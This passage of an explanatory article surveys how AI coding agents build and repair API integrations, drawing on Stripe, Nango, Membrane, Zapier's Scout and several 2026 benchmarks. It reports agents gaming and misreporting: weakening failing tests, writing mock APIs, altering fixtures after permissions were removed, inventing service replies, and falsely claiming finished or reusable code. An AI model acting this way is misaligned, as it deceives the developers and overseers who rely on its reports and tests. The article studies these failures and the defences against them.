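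Bu didn't say how often agents make this choice or what it costs a business. PaymentIntents can still take a payment, but she objected that the design is unnecessarily complex. Stripe also gains when customers adopt its newer products, some of which it charges for separately. Still, a shop calculating tax in several countries would have more code to write and maintain with PaymentIntents, the older interface. A grader that checks only whether a payment succeeded would pass both versions. Stripe's *Reading the signals* describes a reviewer of large customers' integrations who encounters code that looks correct and is mostly correct.

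Stripe's main remedy, like Salesforce's, is to give the agent files of current instructions, which Stripe calls "skills". It also publishes its documentation as plain text, without the menus and buttons that waste an agent's limited context. It has adapted its step-by-step guides so that a developer can copy one into an agent's prompt, and each guide includes the required objects and the order of the API calls.

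In November 2026 Stripe followed the benchmark with new evaluations to find where agents fall short and how to steer them towards better integrations. Prasad and colleagues begin with the choice of interface. They argue that a current one needs less custom code and can help a business avoid a later migration.

### Newer models, marked on their code alone

Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and Paddle's benchmark includes many of them. In its October 2026 edition, ten of the 29 models score 99% or 100%, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

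Paddle instead gives the model one attempt at writing the code. Paddle then searches the code for expected elements and has a language model check it against a list of common mistakes. Neither check runs the code, so a score of 100% doesn't show that a payment would go through, and a browser form that loses focus can't affect the score.

Paddle's checklist does cover details that tests of running software often leave out. InfoQ reports that practitioners complain that many evaluations of agents ignore retries, missing permissions and idempotency. An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once, which matters whenever a service sends the same message again. Paddle checks for this in code that receives its messages. It also checks that customers can cancel only their own subscriptions and keep access until the end of the period they have paid for, and that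 the code doesn't divide amounts in Japanese yen by 100, as it must when converting cents to dollars.

The newest models have evidently learned these rules, at least for Paddle's API and the ten tasks that Paddle describes publicly. But GPT-6 Astra scores 94% on showing a customer's billing history, which is a failure by Stripe's standard. Skills also seem to help. In a July run with 17 models, Paddle (2026) found that they raised the pass rate by 8% on average.

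### When the API doesn't do what its documentation promises

Stripe's agents had a clearly stated task and an API that mostly behaved as documented. *τ^τ-Bench* (pronounced "hyper-tau-bench"; Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested agents without either advantage. Most of the researchers work at Sierra, which builds customer-service agents for other businesses, so the benchmark is independent of Stripe but not of commercial interests.

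A coding agent, which the researchers call the developer, must build a second agent that serves a company's customers. The developer receives the company's records, including handbooks, emails, screenshots and transcripts of support calls. It can also question a client played by a language model. In some tasks, the client knows rules that aren't in any document. The finished agent can look up or change an order only through the client's API, which comes with an OpenAPI specification and reference pages. The developer has eight hours and no internet access.

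The researchers then test the result in conversations with simulated customers. A conversation passes only if the database ends up in the right state and the customer gets the right information. The developer never sees these conversations in advance and has to write its own tests.

Each task also has a budget for running the finished agent. If an agent's average conversation costs 20% more than the budget, its score drops by 20 percentage points. One developer submitted an agent that passed about half of its own tests but cost three times the budget, and it scored zero.

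Claude Opus 5 was the best developer, passing 23.9% of the hidden conversations over 53 tasks, followed by GPT-5.6-sol with 22.0%. Opus 5 is a later model than the one that scored 92% on Stripe's benchmark, so the lower score must come from the tasks and the marking.

Much of that difference has little to do with APIs. Banking accounts for 35 of the 53 tasks, and its rules contain 2,969 separate facts, compared with 85 to 155 in each of the other three fields. Opus 5 passed 5.9% of the banking conversations, compared with 72.8% in retail, 55.9% for an airline and 48.2% in telecoms. The average for those three fields was 59%. On the largest banking tasks, developers searched for keywords and opened fewer than 80 of about 1,700 files.

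An expert working with a model reached 82.2%. Sierra's announcement, *Hyper-𝜏-bench*, describes the expert as "an engineer with deep context". The paper explains that this engineer was one of the benchmark's creators and worked from the correct answers. The score shows that the tasks are possible, but an ordinary engineer with the same records would probably score lower.

The API matters most in ten tasks where the researchers planted faults in it without changing the documentation. They used nine kinds of fault, six of which appear here.

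| Fault | What the documentation promises | What the API does |
|---|---|---|
| Renamed field | A field called `status` | Returns `orderStatus` |
| Changed value | "yes" or "no" | Returns true or false |
| Lost reply | A success code after a booking | Makes the booking, then returns a 504 timeout |
| Delayed work | The change is complete when the reply arrives | Accepts the request and finishes later |
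| Split results | One complete list | Returns part of the list and a marker for the next page |
| Stale data | A change is visible at once | Shows the old details for a while |

The client can't repair any of these, so the developer has to write code that handles them. SpecFix, which only compares a specification with its documentation, would have missed them all.

Developers were good at noticing faults that produced an error, and all of them spotted the lost reply. None noticed that the results were split across pages, even when a test's output included the marker for the next page, probably because a partial list looks just like a complete short one. If the dental practice's calendar service returned only the first 20 appointments of the day, the booking program might offer the twenty-first patient's slot to someone else, even though every request had returned a success code.

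Developers that noticed a fault didn't always handle it well. When a reply is lost, the safe response is to check whether the booking exists before trying again, and to use an idempotency key, a unique label that lets the service recognise a repeated request. Developers that described the problem to the client learned this, and their agents recovered the bookings. The others guessed. One forbade all retries, and another's agent told a customer that a booking had failed when it had gone through.

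Asking the client questions helped more generally. In tasks where only the client knew some of the rules, developers that asked no questions averaged 16%, while those that asked at least four averaged 50%. Part of the gap may be because thorough developers also ask more questions, but they could learn some of the rules only by asking.

Developers' own tests gave them unwarranted confidence. In six runs with the Kimi Code harness, the developer weakened a failing test instead of fixing the agent. In another run, the developer couldn't get bookings to work through the real API, so it wrote a mock API that accepted them and tested against that.

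Even tests written in good faith could mislead, as a retail run by GPT-5.6-sol shows. The model wrote a test in which a customer cancels an order. When the test failed, the model found that the API returned `orderStatus` where the specification had `status`, and it added a few lines to translate one into the other, as a repair loop should. But it had asked about two of the 19 rules that it could have learned only from the client. After 18 minutes, with all ten of its own tests passing, it submitted the agent, which scored 59.7%, compared with 85.8% for the expert's version. The agent failed on company rules that none of the ten tests covered.

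## Hundreds of integrations at once: Nango and Membrane

Nango and Membrane have run agents on far more jobs at once than the 11 projects in Stripe's benchmark or the 53 tasks in *τ^τ-Bench*. Nango reports about 200 integrations in 15 minutes, and Membrane reports 1,000 in a week. Both companies sell platforms for connecting software to outside services, so they have a commercial interest in reporting large numbers and short times.

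The two companies' accounts of what went wrong are more useful than their totals. Nango benefits from these accounts too, because it promotes its instructions for agents by arguing that agents without such help invent endpoints and ship code that compiles but fails in production.

### One line of instructions and a test account

*What we learned building 200+ API integrations with OpenCode* (Guldener, 2026) describes Nango's five-step pipeline. Guldener is Nango's co-founder and chief executive, and OpenCode is an open-source coding agent.

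1. Nango's staff list the operations they want, such as creating a calendar event or sending a Slack message.
2. A fixed program, the orchestrator, prepares a separate folder for each operation, with the files that any Nango integration starts from.
3. The orchestrator starts one OpenCode agent per operation.
4. Each agent reads the API's documentation, writes the code, runs it against a test account and revises it until it works.
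5. Once all the agents have finished, the orchestrator checks their work and combines the operations into one package per API.

The instructions are short. In Guldener's example, the task is "Create a calendar event", with a note to create a calendar first. The agent also gets a link to Google's reference pages and an identifier for the test account. It has to find the right endpoint and the required fields itself.

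It doesn't have to deal with login. The identifier refers to a connection someone has already set up in Nango, which stores and renews the tokens. Naik (2026), in *Using AI coding agents for building API integrations in 2026*, advises against letting an agent write its own login code for every API. Naik works for Nango and would naturally prefer customers to use Nango's. The advice is still reasonable, but it means that Nango's agents normally start with access that the agent in the calendar example had only after a developer granted the missing permission.

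### Forty operations per API

Nango's 200 integrations cover five APIs, an average of 40 each: Google Calendar, Google Drive, Google Sheets, HubSpot (sales and marketing software) and Slack. Model usage cost under $20 for the run, an average of less than 10 cents per integration. The pipeline finished an integration every 4.5 seconds on average, but the agents worked at the same time, so any one of them may have needed most of the 15 minutes.

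An "integration" in this count is often a single operation. Since the orchestrator combines the operations into one package per API, Nango could just as accurately have reported five integrations. Guldener estimates that the work would have taken an engineer about a week, which is 12 minutes per operation in a 40-hour week. Naik, writing for the same company two weeks later, says most teams treat an integration as a project of several weeks, but that kind of integration includes login, a page where customers connect their accounts, and code to receive messages from the service.

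Naik found that any capable agent could write one-time actions, such as sending a message, but that syncs, which repeatedly copy data from a service, were harder. A sync has to record where the last run stopped, read every page of results and detect deleted records. If the dental practice copies its appointments every hour but the code requests only new or changed ones, a cancelled appointment might stay in the practice's system until the patient fails to turn up. Agents often struggled when Nango asked for a whole complex sync in one prompt, and did better when Nango split the work into smaller steps. Guldener's list includes at least one sync, for files, but there is no breakdown of the 200 by type.

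The $20 is also the price of a run after Nango had spent several weeks refining the pipeline on the same five APIs. Guldener (2026), in *Introducing the Nango API integrations builder skill*, explains that whenever an agent got something wrong, Nango's staff analysed the mistake, improved the agents' instructions and ran the generation again. Guldener argues that this forced them to write general rules instead of fixes for single integrations. That may be true, but testing it requires running the finished instructions on unfamiliar APIs and counting the failures, and in April 2026 Nango was still extending its tests to more APIs. The original five are all popular services with extensive documentation, so they are probably easier than most.

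### Passing the test without doing the job

Nango gave its agents few restrictions at first because the staff didn't yet know which ones would matter. Several of the failures that followed happened because the agent could meet its stopping condition in some easier way than producing working code.

The clearest case is altered fixtures. Nango's command-line program records fixtures from the service's replies, and the agent then writes tests that use them. A test passes when the code and the fixture agree, so the agent can fix a failing test by changing either one. Suppose a calendar service sends an appointment's time in a field called `start`, but the agent's code for a booking program looks for `start_time`. If the agent renames the field in the fixture instead of correcting the code, the test will pass. But the live service will still send `start`, so the booking program will show appointments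 without a time.

Nango first removed the agents' permission to edit these files. This helped a little, but some agents found other ways to change them. Nango then tightened the permissions further, told the agents not to edit tests, and made the orchestrator check afterwards that every fixture was unchanged. The check is the most dependable of the three measures because it catches changes made in ways nobody foresaw.

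When a service refused a request, for example with a 403 because the token lacked a permission, agents sometimes invented the reply they expected and continued from there. The tests still passed, because a test can replay an invented reply as easily as a real one. This is worse than altering a fixture that began as a real reply, because the service may never have accepted a single request, and a developer who saw the tests pass would have no reason to suspect it. Agents can no longer modify test data, and a refused request now ends the run. Nango's published instructions tell an agent to stop and report what is missing if its code can't pass validation, and to save responses only after it has passed.

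Agents also made the more familiar mistake of reporting that everything was done when the code didn't compile, failed its tests or didn't perform the operation. An agent like Valente's Ark stops when the model chooses to finish, so a false claim ends the run unless something else checks the work. Nango's orchestrator now compiles the code and runs the tests again. If the claim was false, Nango deletes the agent and restarts the operation from scratch, because recovery often isn't worth the trouble. An attempt costs only 10 cents, and a new agent doesn't inherit the old one's mistaken conclusions.

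Borrowed test data did less harm. One agent needed a calendar event's identifier for a test and took one from another agent's folder instead of creating an event. This worked because the test only needed an existing event, but it would have failed once the other agent deleted the event. If both agents had changed the event, they could also have interfered with each other's results. Nango now confines each agent to its own folder and gives it better instructions for creating test data.

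Agents also tried to use commands that Nango's command-line program doesn't have. An agent could try these commands any number of times and still succeed if it eventually found another way, so the stopping condition didn't discourage the attempts, though it didn't directly reward them either. Some agents kept trying a nonexistent command even though their instructions had told them to call Nango's API. Nango mostly addresses this with clearer instructions, although the orchestrator also searches each agent's messages for signs of common problems. Guldener thought some of the invented commands were good ideas, and Nango is considering adding a few.

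The orchestrator's checks are sensible and easy to run, but they mostly repeat work on saved replies. Guldener lists the tests, the compiler, a program that looks for suspicious code, the search through messages and the check on fixtures, but no new request to the live service. The evidence that the service accepted the code therefore comes from the agent's own earlier run and the replies saved from it, which is why it matters so much that the agent can't edit those replies. An unaltered reply is good evidence that the service accepted the request, the third meaning of "it works". It doesn't show that the event was added to the right calendar, and a task as short as "Create a calendar event" doesn't specify which calendar that is.

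Guldener concludes that agents aren't ready to ship every integration without help. Naik warns that some agent-written code reaches production without human review, especially when a customer's own agent builds an integration on demand. Naik recommends running such code in isolation, with limited network access and a log of every execution. Isolation limits the damage that a faulty or malicious function can do elsewhere, but a function with permission to cancel appointments can still cancel the wrong one.

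### Why the last error message misleads

Nango's staff found that when a run failed, the agent's final error often had little to do with its original mistake. In a typical failure, the agent invented a command, misread the resulting error, and then caused a new problem with a workaround based on that misreading.

Suppose an agent tries to list the calendars in the test account with Nango's command-line program, using a command that doesn't exist. The command fails, and the agent concludes that the account has no calendars, so it writes extra code to create one each time the function runs. After a few dozen runs, the service returns an error because the account has reached its limit for new calendars, and the agent reports that the limit is too low. The solution is to correct the first command and delete the extra code, but a developer who acted on the report would ask the service for a higher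 limit.

This is a weakness of the repair loop itself, because the agent normally works on the most recent error. Each repair can be a reasonable response to that error and still take the code further from a solution. Nango's staff now read the record of a failed run from the beginning to look for the first false assumption. They also found failures caused by wrong parameters, mistaken ideas about permissions and faults in the starting files that Nango had generated.

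They also read the records of successful runs and found that some agents had reached a correct result only after a long detour around a problem that Nango had caused. Guldener says that fixing these problems raised the pass rate and reduced cost and running time, but gives no figures. People are therefore still involved, but they spend much less of their time writing individual operations than reading records and rewriting instructions.

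### Membrane's thousand connectors

Nango's agents wrote many operations for a few services, while Membrane used a two-phase pipeline to set up access to 1,000 services and add a selection of common operations.

The first phase deals with login, which Membrane considers the hardest part of any integration. An agent running on Claude starts with detailed instructions on Membrane's platform and how to build a connector, so the prompt for each job contains only the application's name and web address. The agent searches for the API's documentation, works out whether the service uses OAuth, an API key or something else, and fills in the settings. It also writes a function to test the connection and the code that attaches the credentials to each API request. This takes about two and a half minutes on average, with up to ten agents working at once.

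A program then checks the result against a schema, which lists the fields a connector must have and the format of each. If something is missing or malformed, the agent can correct it. Membrane publishes the connectors that pass and marks the others for people to review. If the API no longer exists, the agent has instructions to leave the login settings empty and explain why.

In the second phase, new agents give each connector a package of actions, such as creating a message or listing projects. Membrane aims to cover about 80% of typical use and leaves customers to build the rest.

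Membrane estimates that a developer would take 30 to 60 minutes per integration and about a year to build 1,000, but at that rate 1,000 integrations would take 500 to 1,000 hours, or three to six months of full-time work. At two and a half minutes per connector, ten agents could finish 1,000 connectors in a little over four hours, so most of the week must have been spent on the actions, repeated runs and other work. Membrane doesn't say how many connectors failed validation or how long its staff spent on them.

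### What a schema check can't show

The most important limit reported in Membrane's article is that its agents didn't use real API keys or complete any OAuth logins. They sent requests to the live services only to confirm that each API could be reached and was responding. Most business software requires a login, and these agents can't have had a request accepted for any action that needs one.

A 401 reply to a request without credentials suggests that the address is right and that the service expects a login. It doesn't show which kind of login, or whether the connector would perform it correctly. Membrane's own schema describes what its platform needs from a connector, not how the outside API works, so passing the schema check doesn't establish even the second meaning of "it works", that requests obey the API's specification.

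The table shows which checks would expose five invented mistakes in a connector for the dental practice's calendar service.

| Mistake | Schema check | Request without a login | Request from a test account |
|---|---|---|---|
| A required setting is missing | Yes | No | Probably |
| The web address leads to a server that doesn't exist | No | Yes | Yes |
| The connector asks for `calendar.write`, but the permission's name is `calendars.write` | No | No | Yes |
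| The word `Bearer` is missing before the token | No | No | Yes |
| "Cancel appointment" cancels every weekly repeat as well | No | No | Only if somebody looks at the calendar |

A login mistake affects everything built on it, as in the faulty specifications that SpecFix repaired. Membrane's second phase adds actions to any connector that has passed the schema check, so one wrong login setting could make a whole package useless.

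Membrane's staff review agents' sessions mainly where automated validation has failed. A connector with a plausible but wrong permission passes validation and goes straight to customers. In its documentation, Membrane says that human experts "review and validate integration packages", which sounds more thorough than the process in the article. One person reviewing 1,000 packages in a 40-hour week would have 2.4 minutes for each. The experts may check some packages later, or check only the popular ones.

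Membrane calls the lack of real logins its biggest gap, and says it is building software to sign up for test accounts and log in automatically. Until that works, its connectors are best treated as well-organised first drafts. They could still save a developer time, particularly for the old and poorly documented services that Membrane planned to launch first, although those services' documentation is also the most likely to mislead an agent.

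### A perfect score without the requested library

Nango and Membrane are describing their own products, but independent researchers have seen some of the same behaviour. *Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026), a study from Microsoft, gave agents a task unrelated to APIs. They had to rebuild an interactive table from Fluent UI, Microsoft's collection of web page components, in a different programming framework. The instructions asked for a library that other programs could reuse and specifically ruled out a single large demonstration.

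The researchers wrote 222 tests that operate the table in a browser, for example by sorting rows, selecting them or resizing columns. A library doesn't display anything by itself, so the tests run on a demonstration page that is supposed to use it. The researchers did 18 runs, half with Claude Opus 4.7 and half with GPT-5.5. In 12 of them, the agent could run the tests and see which ones failed, but couldn't read their code. The researchers then checked whether four main functions of the table were really in the library.

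| Agent's use of the tests | Runs | Tests passed | Runs with a function missing from the library or unused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No access | 6 | 148 to 189 | 0 |
| Had access but never ran them | 1 | 161 | 0 |
| Ran them | 11 | 221 or 222 | 7 |

Without the tests, the agents wrote real but incomplete libraries. When the agents had the tests, they got nearly everything to work on the demonstration page, but in seven of the 11 runs they wrote at least one function into the page itself, and the library's version was missing or never used.

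To confirm this, Ma and colleagues disabled the library's code for resizing columns and reran the 29 resizing tests. In one GPT-5.5 run that had scored a perfect 222, all 29 still passed because the page had its own copy of the code. In a Claude run with the same score, the page did use the library, and 12 tests failed.

The agents' reports did not help distinguish the two. In one run GPT-5.5 put everything into a single file of 1,758 lines, with no library, and reported that it had implemented the reusable parts of the table. Guldener describes the same kind of false claim of completion, but here the code compiled and passed nearly every test. Nango's checks would have missed it, because the agent had not altered a test or invented a reply, and running the tests again would have given the same high score.

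The experiment used only one task, with three runs for each combination of agent and instructions, and the researchers leave open how common the behaviour is. With access to the tests, Claude did it in two of six runs and GPT-5.5 in five of six, but that is too few runs to rank them. The comparison between conditions is also a little uneven. Agents without the tests didn't write a demonstration page, so the researchers wrote one for them, and those agents had no page in which to put the code instead.

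Still, something similar could easily happen in an integration. Nango wanted its agents to use certain functions in its SDK, but some wrote their own workarounds, which passed the tests. Nango now lets an agent skip such a function only if it leaves a comment explaining why. Having to write the comment often led the agent to use the function after all. The Microsoft researchers' method would also work well for integrations. A developer could block the program's access to the outside service and repeat a test that is supposed to use it. If the test still passes, the reply must be coming from somewhere else. As another defence, the software company StrongDM hides some test scenarios from the agent.

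### Feedback that names the fault

In the Microsoft experiment, the agents could see which tests failed but got no criticism of how they had built the library. *Trace2Eval* (Shi, Jie and colleagues, 2026) tested more detailed feedback. It reconstructed 129 tasks from records of real people's work with coding agents, had agents attempt them, and then gave each agent a list of faults and a chance to revise.

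One of the tasks is close to an API integration. The model GLM-5.2, working in the Claude Code harness, had to add a login endpoint to an existing program. It wrote most of the structure and tried to compile it, but the machine lacked the necessary build tools. The agent looked for them but didn't install them, and it finished without running the endpoint. When the evaluation system later compiled the code, the results showed that some of the source was cut off and that parts of the program were incompatible.

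A judging model scored the result from 0 to 2 on each of 11 criteria. The code got full marks for readability and zero for execution, for a total of 46.97 out of 100. Separate agents, also running on GLM-5.2, turned the judge's notes into instructions that listed the faulty files and required the service to compile and answer a login request before the task counted as finished. This time the coding agent installed the tools, compiled the program, fixed the errors that appeared in other files, started the service and sent it a login request. The total rose to 98.49.

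GLM-5.2 also added a small web page with a login form, which wasn't part of the task, and the scores for interaction and presentation both went from 0 to 2. Those two criteria account for about 18 of the 51.5 points gained. Without the three user-experience criteria, the score still rises from 62.5 to 100. The most important improvement doesn't depend on the judge's taste, since the program didn't compile before and answered login requests afterwards.

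The login service is also an example the researchers chose to show a success. Across 19 combinations of model and harness, feedback raised the average score by 10.05 points. Agents that received the original request again without feedback improved by 4.3 points on average, so a fair part of the benefit comes from having another attempt. Some tasks also got worse after feedback. With GLM-5.2 in Claude Code, 84 improved and 30 declined. In another case, MiniMax-M3 added the missing endpoints to a shopping application, but the application's own pages still sent requests that didn't match them.

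The scores are rough. Shi and colleagues measured the judge's agreement with human assessors on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The average was 0.14, compared with 0.34 between two people. The feedback was also based on the same criteria as the second score, so the agents had in effect learned what would score well. Given the Microsoft experiment, this probably raised the score more than it improved the work.

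The login service suggests that Nango's policy of deleting an agent that falsely claims to have finished is less suited to larger changes. Retrying a single operation costs 10 cents, and a failed attempt contains little worth saving. But GLM-5.2's first attempt was a change to a larger program, and much of it was usable once the agent had installed a compiler and received a list of faults. Guldener doesn't report giving agents such a list before deleting them, so it isn't clear how many of Nango's failed runs a precise diagnosis could have rescued.

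## Repairing integrations when the other company's API changes: Zapier's Scout

After an agent finishes an integration, the service it connects to keeps changing. The service's owner may rename a field, withdraw an old version of the API, require a different login or lower the limit on requests. The integration then stops working even though nobody has changed its code.

Zapier, which sells software for passing data between other companies' applications, publishes monthly lists of repairs. The August 2026 list in *What's New* (cameronjp, 2026) includes a fix for a failed login to the messaging service 2Chat after an API endpoint changed. cameronjp's May list includes fixes for outdated settings that caused 403 errors and an AI step that returned a blank result with no error. Vendors can sometimes make a change less disruptive. When the accounting service QuickBooks moved its webhook messages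 to a new format, the integration company Merge (2026) made its software accept both the old and new formats.

Changes that don't make any request fail are the hardest to notice. Suppose the dental practice is in London, and in January its calendar service starts giving appointment times in UTC, the international reference time, instead of local time. The field is still called `start`, and in winter the two times are the same. When the clocks go forward in March, a nine o'clock appointment appears in the booking program as 08:00, and the patient gets a reminder to come an hour early. Every request has returned a success code, so the practice first learns of the problem when a patient calls to complain.

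### How Scout developed

In *Your Support Team Should Ship Code* (2025), Zapier product manager Lisa Orr calls this gradual decay "app erosion". At the time of her talk, Zapier had more than 8,000 integrations, some about 14 years old. Zapier learned about many of the failures from customers, whose support tickets were arriving faster than staff could handle them.

About two years before the talk, Zapier began letting support staff repair integrations. Some were already doing so unofficially, and many hoped to become engineers. The company started with four apps and allowed only fixes. An engineer had to review every merge request, which is a proposed change to the main code.

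Orr led a parallel experiment, Scout, to test whether AI could speed up the repairs. Her team watched people fix integrations, and she fixed some herself. People spent much of the time gathering information before they changed any code. They had to read the provider's documentation, search Zapier's logs, and look online for others who had had the same bug.

The team built a separate tool for each of several steps. One, called Diagnosis, gathered the information and used a language model to suggest what was wrong. Another wrote tests, and a third used an ordinary search to find suitable test cases. The team put the tools on an internal website called Autocode and asked engineers to try them. Few did, because they already disliked having to visit so many web pages and Autocode added another. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, also came out around this time and made some of the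 tools unnecessary.

Diagnosis was the exception. Support staff liked it enough to ask for it to be built into the automation that created their tickets, so each ticket came with a diagnosis. The team later used MCP to bring its tools into Cursor, but Diagnosis was frustratingly slow for engineers waiting for a result. Some engineers never used the tools, and others used only a few.

Orr's team then built Scout Agent, which runs the tools in order without anyone choosing between them. Diagnosis was slow, but this mattered less with Scout Agent because it does its work before a person picks up the ticket.

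### Who reviews what

When a support issue comes in, Scout diagnoses it and decides whether it can write a fix. If so, it runs three automated phases, "plan, execute, and validate", and attaches the resulting merge request to the ticket. Orr doesn't explain which tests the validation phase runs, or whether every fix comes with new tests. Two groups of people then review the work.

| Stage | Who does it | What they decide |
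|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Scout | What kind of problem it is, and whether Scout can fix it |
| Writing the fix | Scout | How to change the integration |
| First review | Support staff | Whether the fix solves the customer's problem |
| Second review | Engineers | Whether the code is acceptable |

If support staff don't like the fix, they can tell Scout what to change by chatting with it in GitLab, where Zapier manages its code. Scout then prepares a new version. Engineers see the merge request only after support has accepted it.

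Orr says that Scout generates 40% of the support team's app fixes, which doesn't include repairs by Zapier's engineers. She doesn't say how many of Scout's merge requests people rejected or had to correct, so the 40% figure doesn't show Scout's success rate. She gives an accuracy of 70% to 75% for Scout's decisions about what kind of problem it has and whether it can fix it, but no figure for the accuracy of its code. With Scout's help, some support staff went from shipping one or two fixes a week to shipping three or four.

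An accuracy of 70% to 75% is tolerable at this stage. If Scout wrongly judges that it can fix a problem, a reviewer wastes some time on a bad merge request. If it passes over a problem it could have fixed, a person handles the ticket as before. The same accuracy would be far too low for code that went straight to customers.

### What support staff and engineers can each judge

Someone repairing an integration has an advantage over someone building one, because they have a failing example to work from. The dental practice can point to an appointment that is listed at 08:00 and should be at 09:00. Checking that the time is now correct is a better way to tell when the repair is finished than checking for a success code, which the service was already returning when the time was wrong.

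But an integration in use also has behaviour that mustn't change, as in Stripe's version-upgrade task. Suppose an agent fixes the dental practice's problem by adding an hour to every appointment. A support worker who tests the fix with the practice's own data will see that the nine o'clock appointment is now correct. An engineer who reads the code should notice that it will be wrong again in October, and that it's already wrong for a clinic in Madrid that uses the same integration. The engineer is also better able to spot a fix that asks for more permissions than it needs.

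Support staff can catch other mistakes. For example, another London clinic might have noticed the error in April and added a step to its own workflow that moves every appointment an hour later. Once Zapier released a proper fix, that clinic's nine o'clock appointments would appear at ten. The extra step isn't in the integration's code, but the support worker who suggested it might remember it.

Orr argues that support staff are the best people to validate a fix, because an engineer might change the behaviour in a way that suits some customers but not the one who complained. Support staff also work on the problem while the logs still exist, which may no longer be true after a ticket has spent months in an engineering backlog. Her argument is convincing for the customer who complained, but other customers depend more on the engineers' review.

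To protect existing users, Zapier also blocks developers from moving them from one major version of an integration to another, and it waits until its support team has verified a bug fix before telling affected users that the bug is fixed. Ownership also complicates repairs, because many of the integrations belong to the companies whose apps they connect. Under Zapier's *Manage integration maintenance preferences*, its engineers may repair these partners' public integrations unless the partner opts out. Even if a partner has opted out, they may fix a severe bug that is harming customers, but they have to keep the change small and explain it to the partner.

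### Automated repair at Plaid

Plaid connects financial apps to people's bank accounts. *Inside Plaid* (Chopra and Chen, 2025) puts its network at more than 12,000 institutions. When a small bank changes how customers log in, Plaid's connection to it can break.

Plaid's repair system, Fix My Connection, monitors thousands of connections for signs of trouble, so it doesn't have to wait for a support ticket. Its agents then write scripts to repair the broken connections, according to Chetlapalli and Vira (2025) in *Agents in Action*. They say the repairs have enabled more than 2 million successful logins and cut the average repair time by 90%. Chopra and Chen say that Plaid handles over 600,000 new connections a day, so 2 million logins would be only three or four days' worth if logins and new connections are comparable.

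Chetlapalli and Vira don't say whether anyone reviews the scripts before Plaid uses them, though they describe what human reviewers do for the other agent in the same post, which labels financial transactions. Less review may be reasonable for logins, because a broken login usually fails visibly and a repaired one can be tested immediately. Monitoring for visible failures wouldn't detect errors such as appointments that are an hour early.

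### How often agents succeed

Most research on this kind of repair concerns code libraries. Developers can usually choose when to upgrade a library, and can run the old and new versions side by side. The owner of a web API can change it for everyone at once, and the old version may no longer be available for comparison. Success rates for libraries are therefore only a rough guide to success rates for integrations.

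In *Byam* (2025), OpenAI's o3-mini repaired 27% of the builds that library upgrades had broken. Newer models do better, but the results depend heavily on the test. *DepRepair* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports success on 89.5% of 95 upgrades with GPT-5.5. *Update from Hell* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten combinations of model and harness on 203 upgrades. The best combination, which also used GPT-5.5, completed 49.3% of them, and all ten failed on the same 65.

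The gap most likely exists because Yang and colleagues chose well-documented upgrades of ten popular libraries and told the model what had changed and which parts of the program it affected. The agents in the harder test had to find this out themselves. When Luo and colleagues gave the best combination general instructions to read the migration guide, find all the affected code and test the result, its score rose to 56.7%.

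Yang and colleagues found that giving agents a library's raw release notes lowered their success rates by up to 23 percentage points, whereas giving them a short list of rules distilled from the same notes raised the rates. Similarly, in experiments by Maninger and colleagues, models copied unneeded parameters from retrieved documentation. Yang's finding supports Zapier's decision to do the diagnosis first.

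Luo and colleagues labelled 36.5% of the failed runs as incomplete migrations. In one case, a library had switched to a larger number type for its identifiers. Two agents updated the code that called the library but did not change a helper function that converted the identifiers back to the old type.

Another 31.5% produced the wrong behaviour, sometimes because the agent had preserved old behaviour that was meant to change. After one upgrade, a database was supposed to report an error when a sum became too large. Two agents added code to keep the previous behaviour, and so failed the test. An instruction to "keep everything working as before" would have encouraged the same mistake. Somebody has to decide which behaviour the users still need, because that can't be determined from the code.

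### Changes that produce no error

*Who Broke Me?* (Chen, Bi and colleagues, 2026) studied 100 library upgrades that changed what a function did without changing how programs call it. In one case, a chatbot for choosing coffee shops called a library function to get three random suggestions. After the upgrade, the same call returned only one, and the chatbot's tests failed without any mention of the library.

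Two inexpensive models repaired 49.7% and 60.0% of such cases without help. In about two thirds of their failed runs, they never identified which function had changed. In most runs, they didn't look at the new library's code or documentation. The documentation might not have helped, since Chen, Bi and colleagues cite an earlier study in which only 27.7% of incompatible changes in behaviour were documented.

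Their program, BBCFixer, runs the failing test with the old library and then with the new one, recording the result of each library call. It looks for the first relevant call whose result differs and uses the called function's name to find the matching part of the library's code changes. The agent gets both pieces of evidence before it starts. This raised the two success rates to 58.0% and 67.3%. In the coffee-shop case, the agent identified the cause within five steps, whereas without the evidence it kept editing the wrong function until it reached the 100-step limit.

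A team that maintains an integration can't normally run last year's version of another company's service, but it may have last year's fixtures. Even out of date, they are good evidence of what the service used to do. If a saved reply gives the time of a June appointment as 09:00 and the service now gives 08:00 for the same appointment, the difference points directly to the cause.

BBCFixer needs a failing test, and a silent change may not cause one. Tests written by language models don't yet solve this problem. *VulnBump* (2026) cites a tool whose generated tests detected at most 30.3% of breaking updates, and almost all the breakages they caught were crashes.

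Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Accepted but Wrong*, examined the check that a repair must pass before release. They wrote 73 tasks based on documented changes to Python, Node.js and the database SQLite, listed the possible repairs for each, and counted how many wrong repairs would pass. A check that used only typical inputs let through 41% of the wrong repairs. Adding a single input chosen to exercise the change described in the release note cut this to 6.5%. For the dental practice, that change would be the switch to UTC, and a suitable extra input would be a December appointment, which would expose the repair that adds an hour to everything.

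A language model that saw the release note but not the code chose inputs nearly as well as the researchers did. With up to three inputs from the model, the check let through 7.0% of wrong repairs. In seven of the 73 tasks no correct repair was possible, so the right response was to release nothing. Scout similarly decides whether it can fix an issue.

Those percentages come from repairs assembled from a fixed set of code fragments. When models wrote whole programs, 52% of the wrong programs from OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b passed without the extra input, and 11% passed with it. For OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6-luna, the share fell only from 71% to 48%. The newer model made fewer mistakes, but they were harder to catch. The method also depends on a release note, so if the provider changes its API without publishing one, the support ticket may still be the first warning.

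## Releasing code no person has reviewed: StrongDM's imitation services

At Zapier, support staff and engineers both examine Scout's repairs before customers receive them. StrongDM, which sells software for controlling who can use a company's computer systems, set up a team to work without that kind of review. McCarthy, StrongDM's co-founder and chief technology officer, started the team in July 2025 with Jay Taylor and Navan Chauhan. The team's two rules are that people must not write code and must not review it (McCarthy, 2026, *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*).

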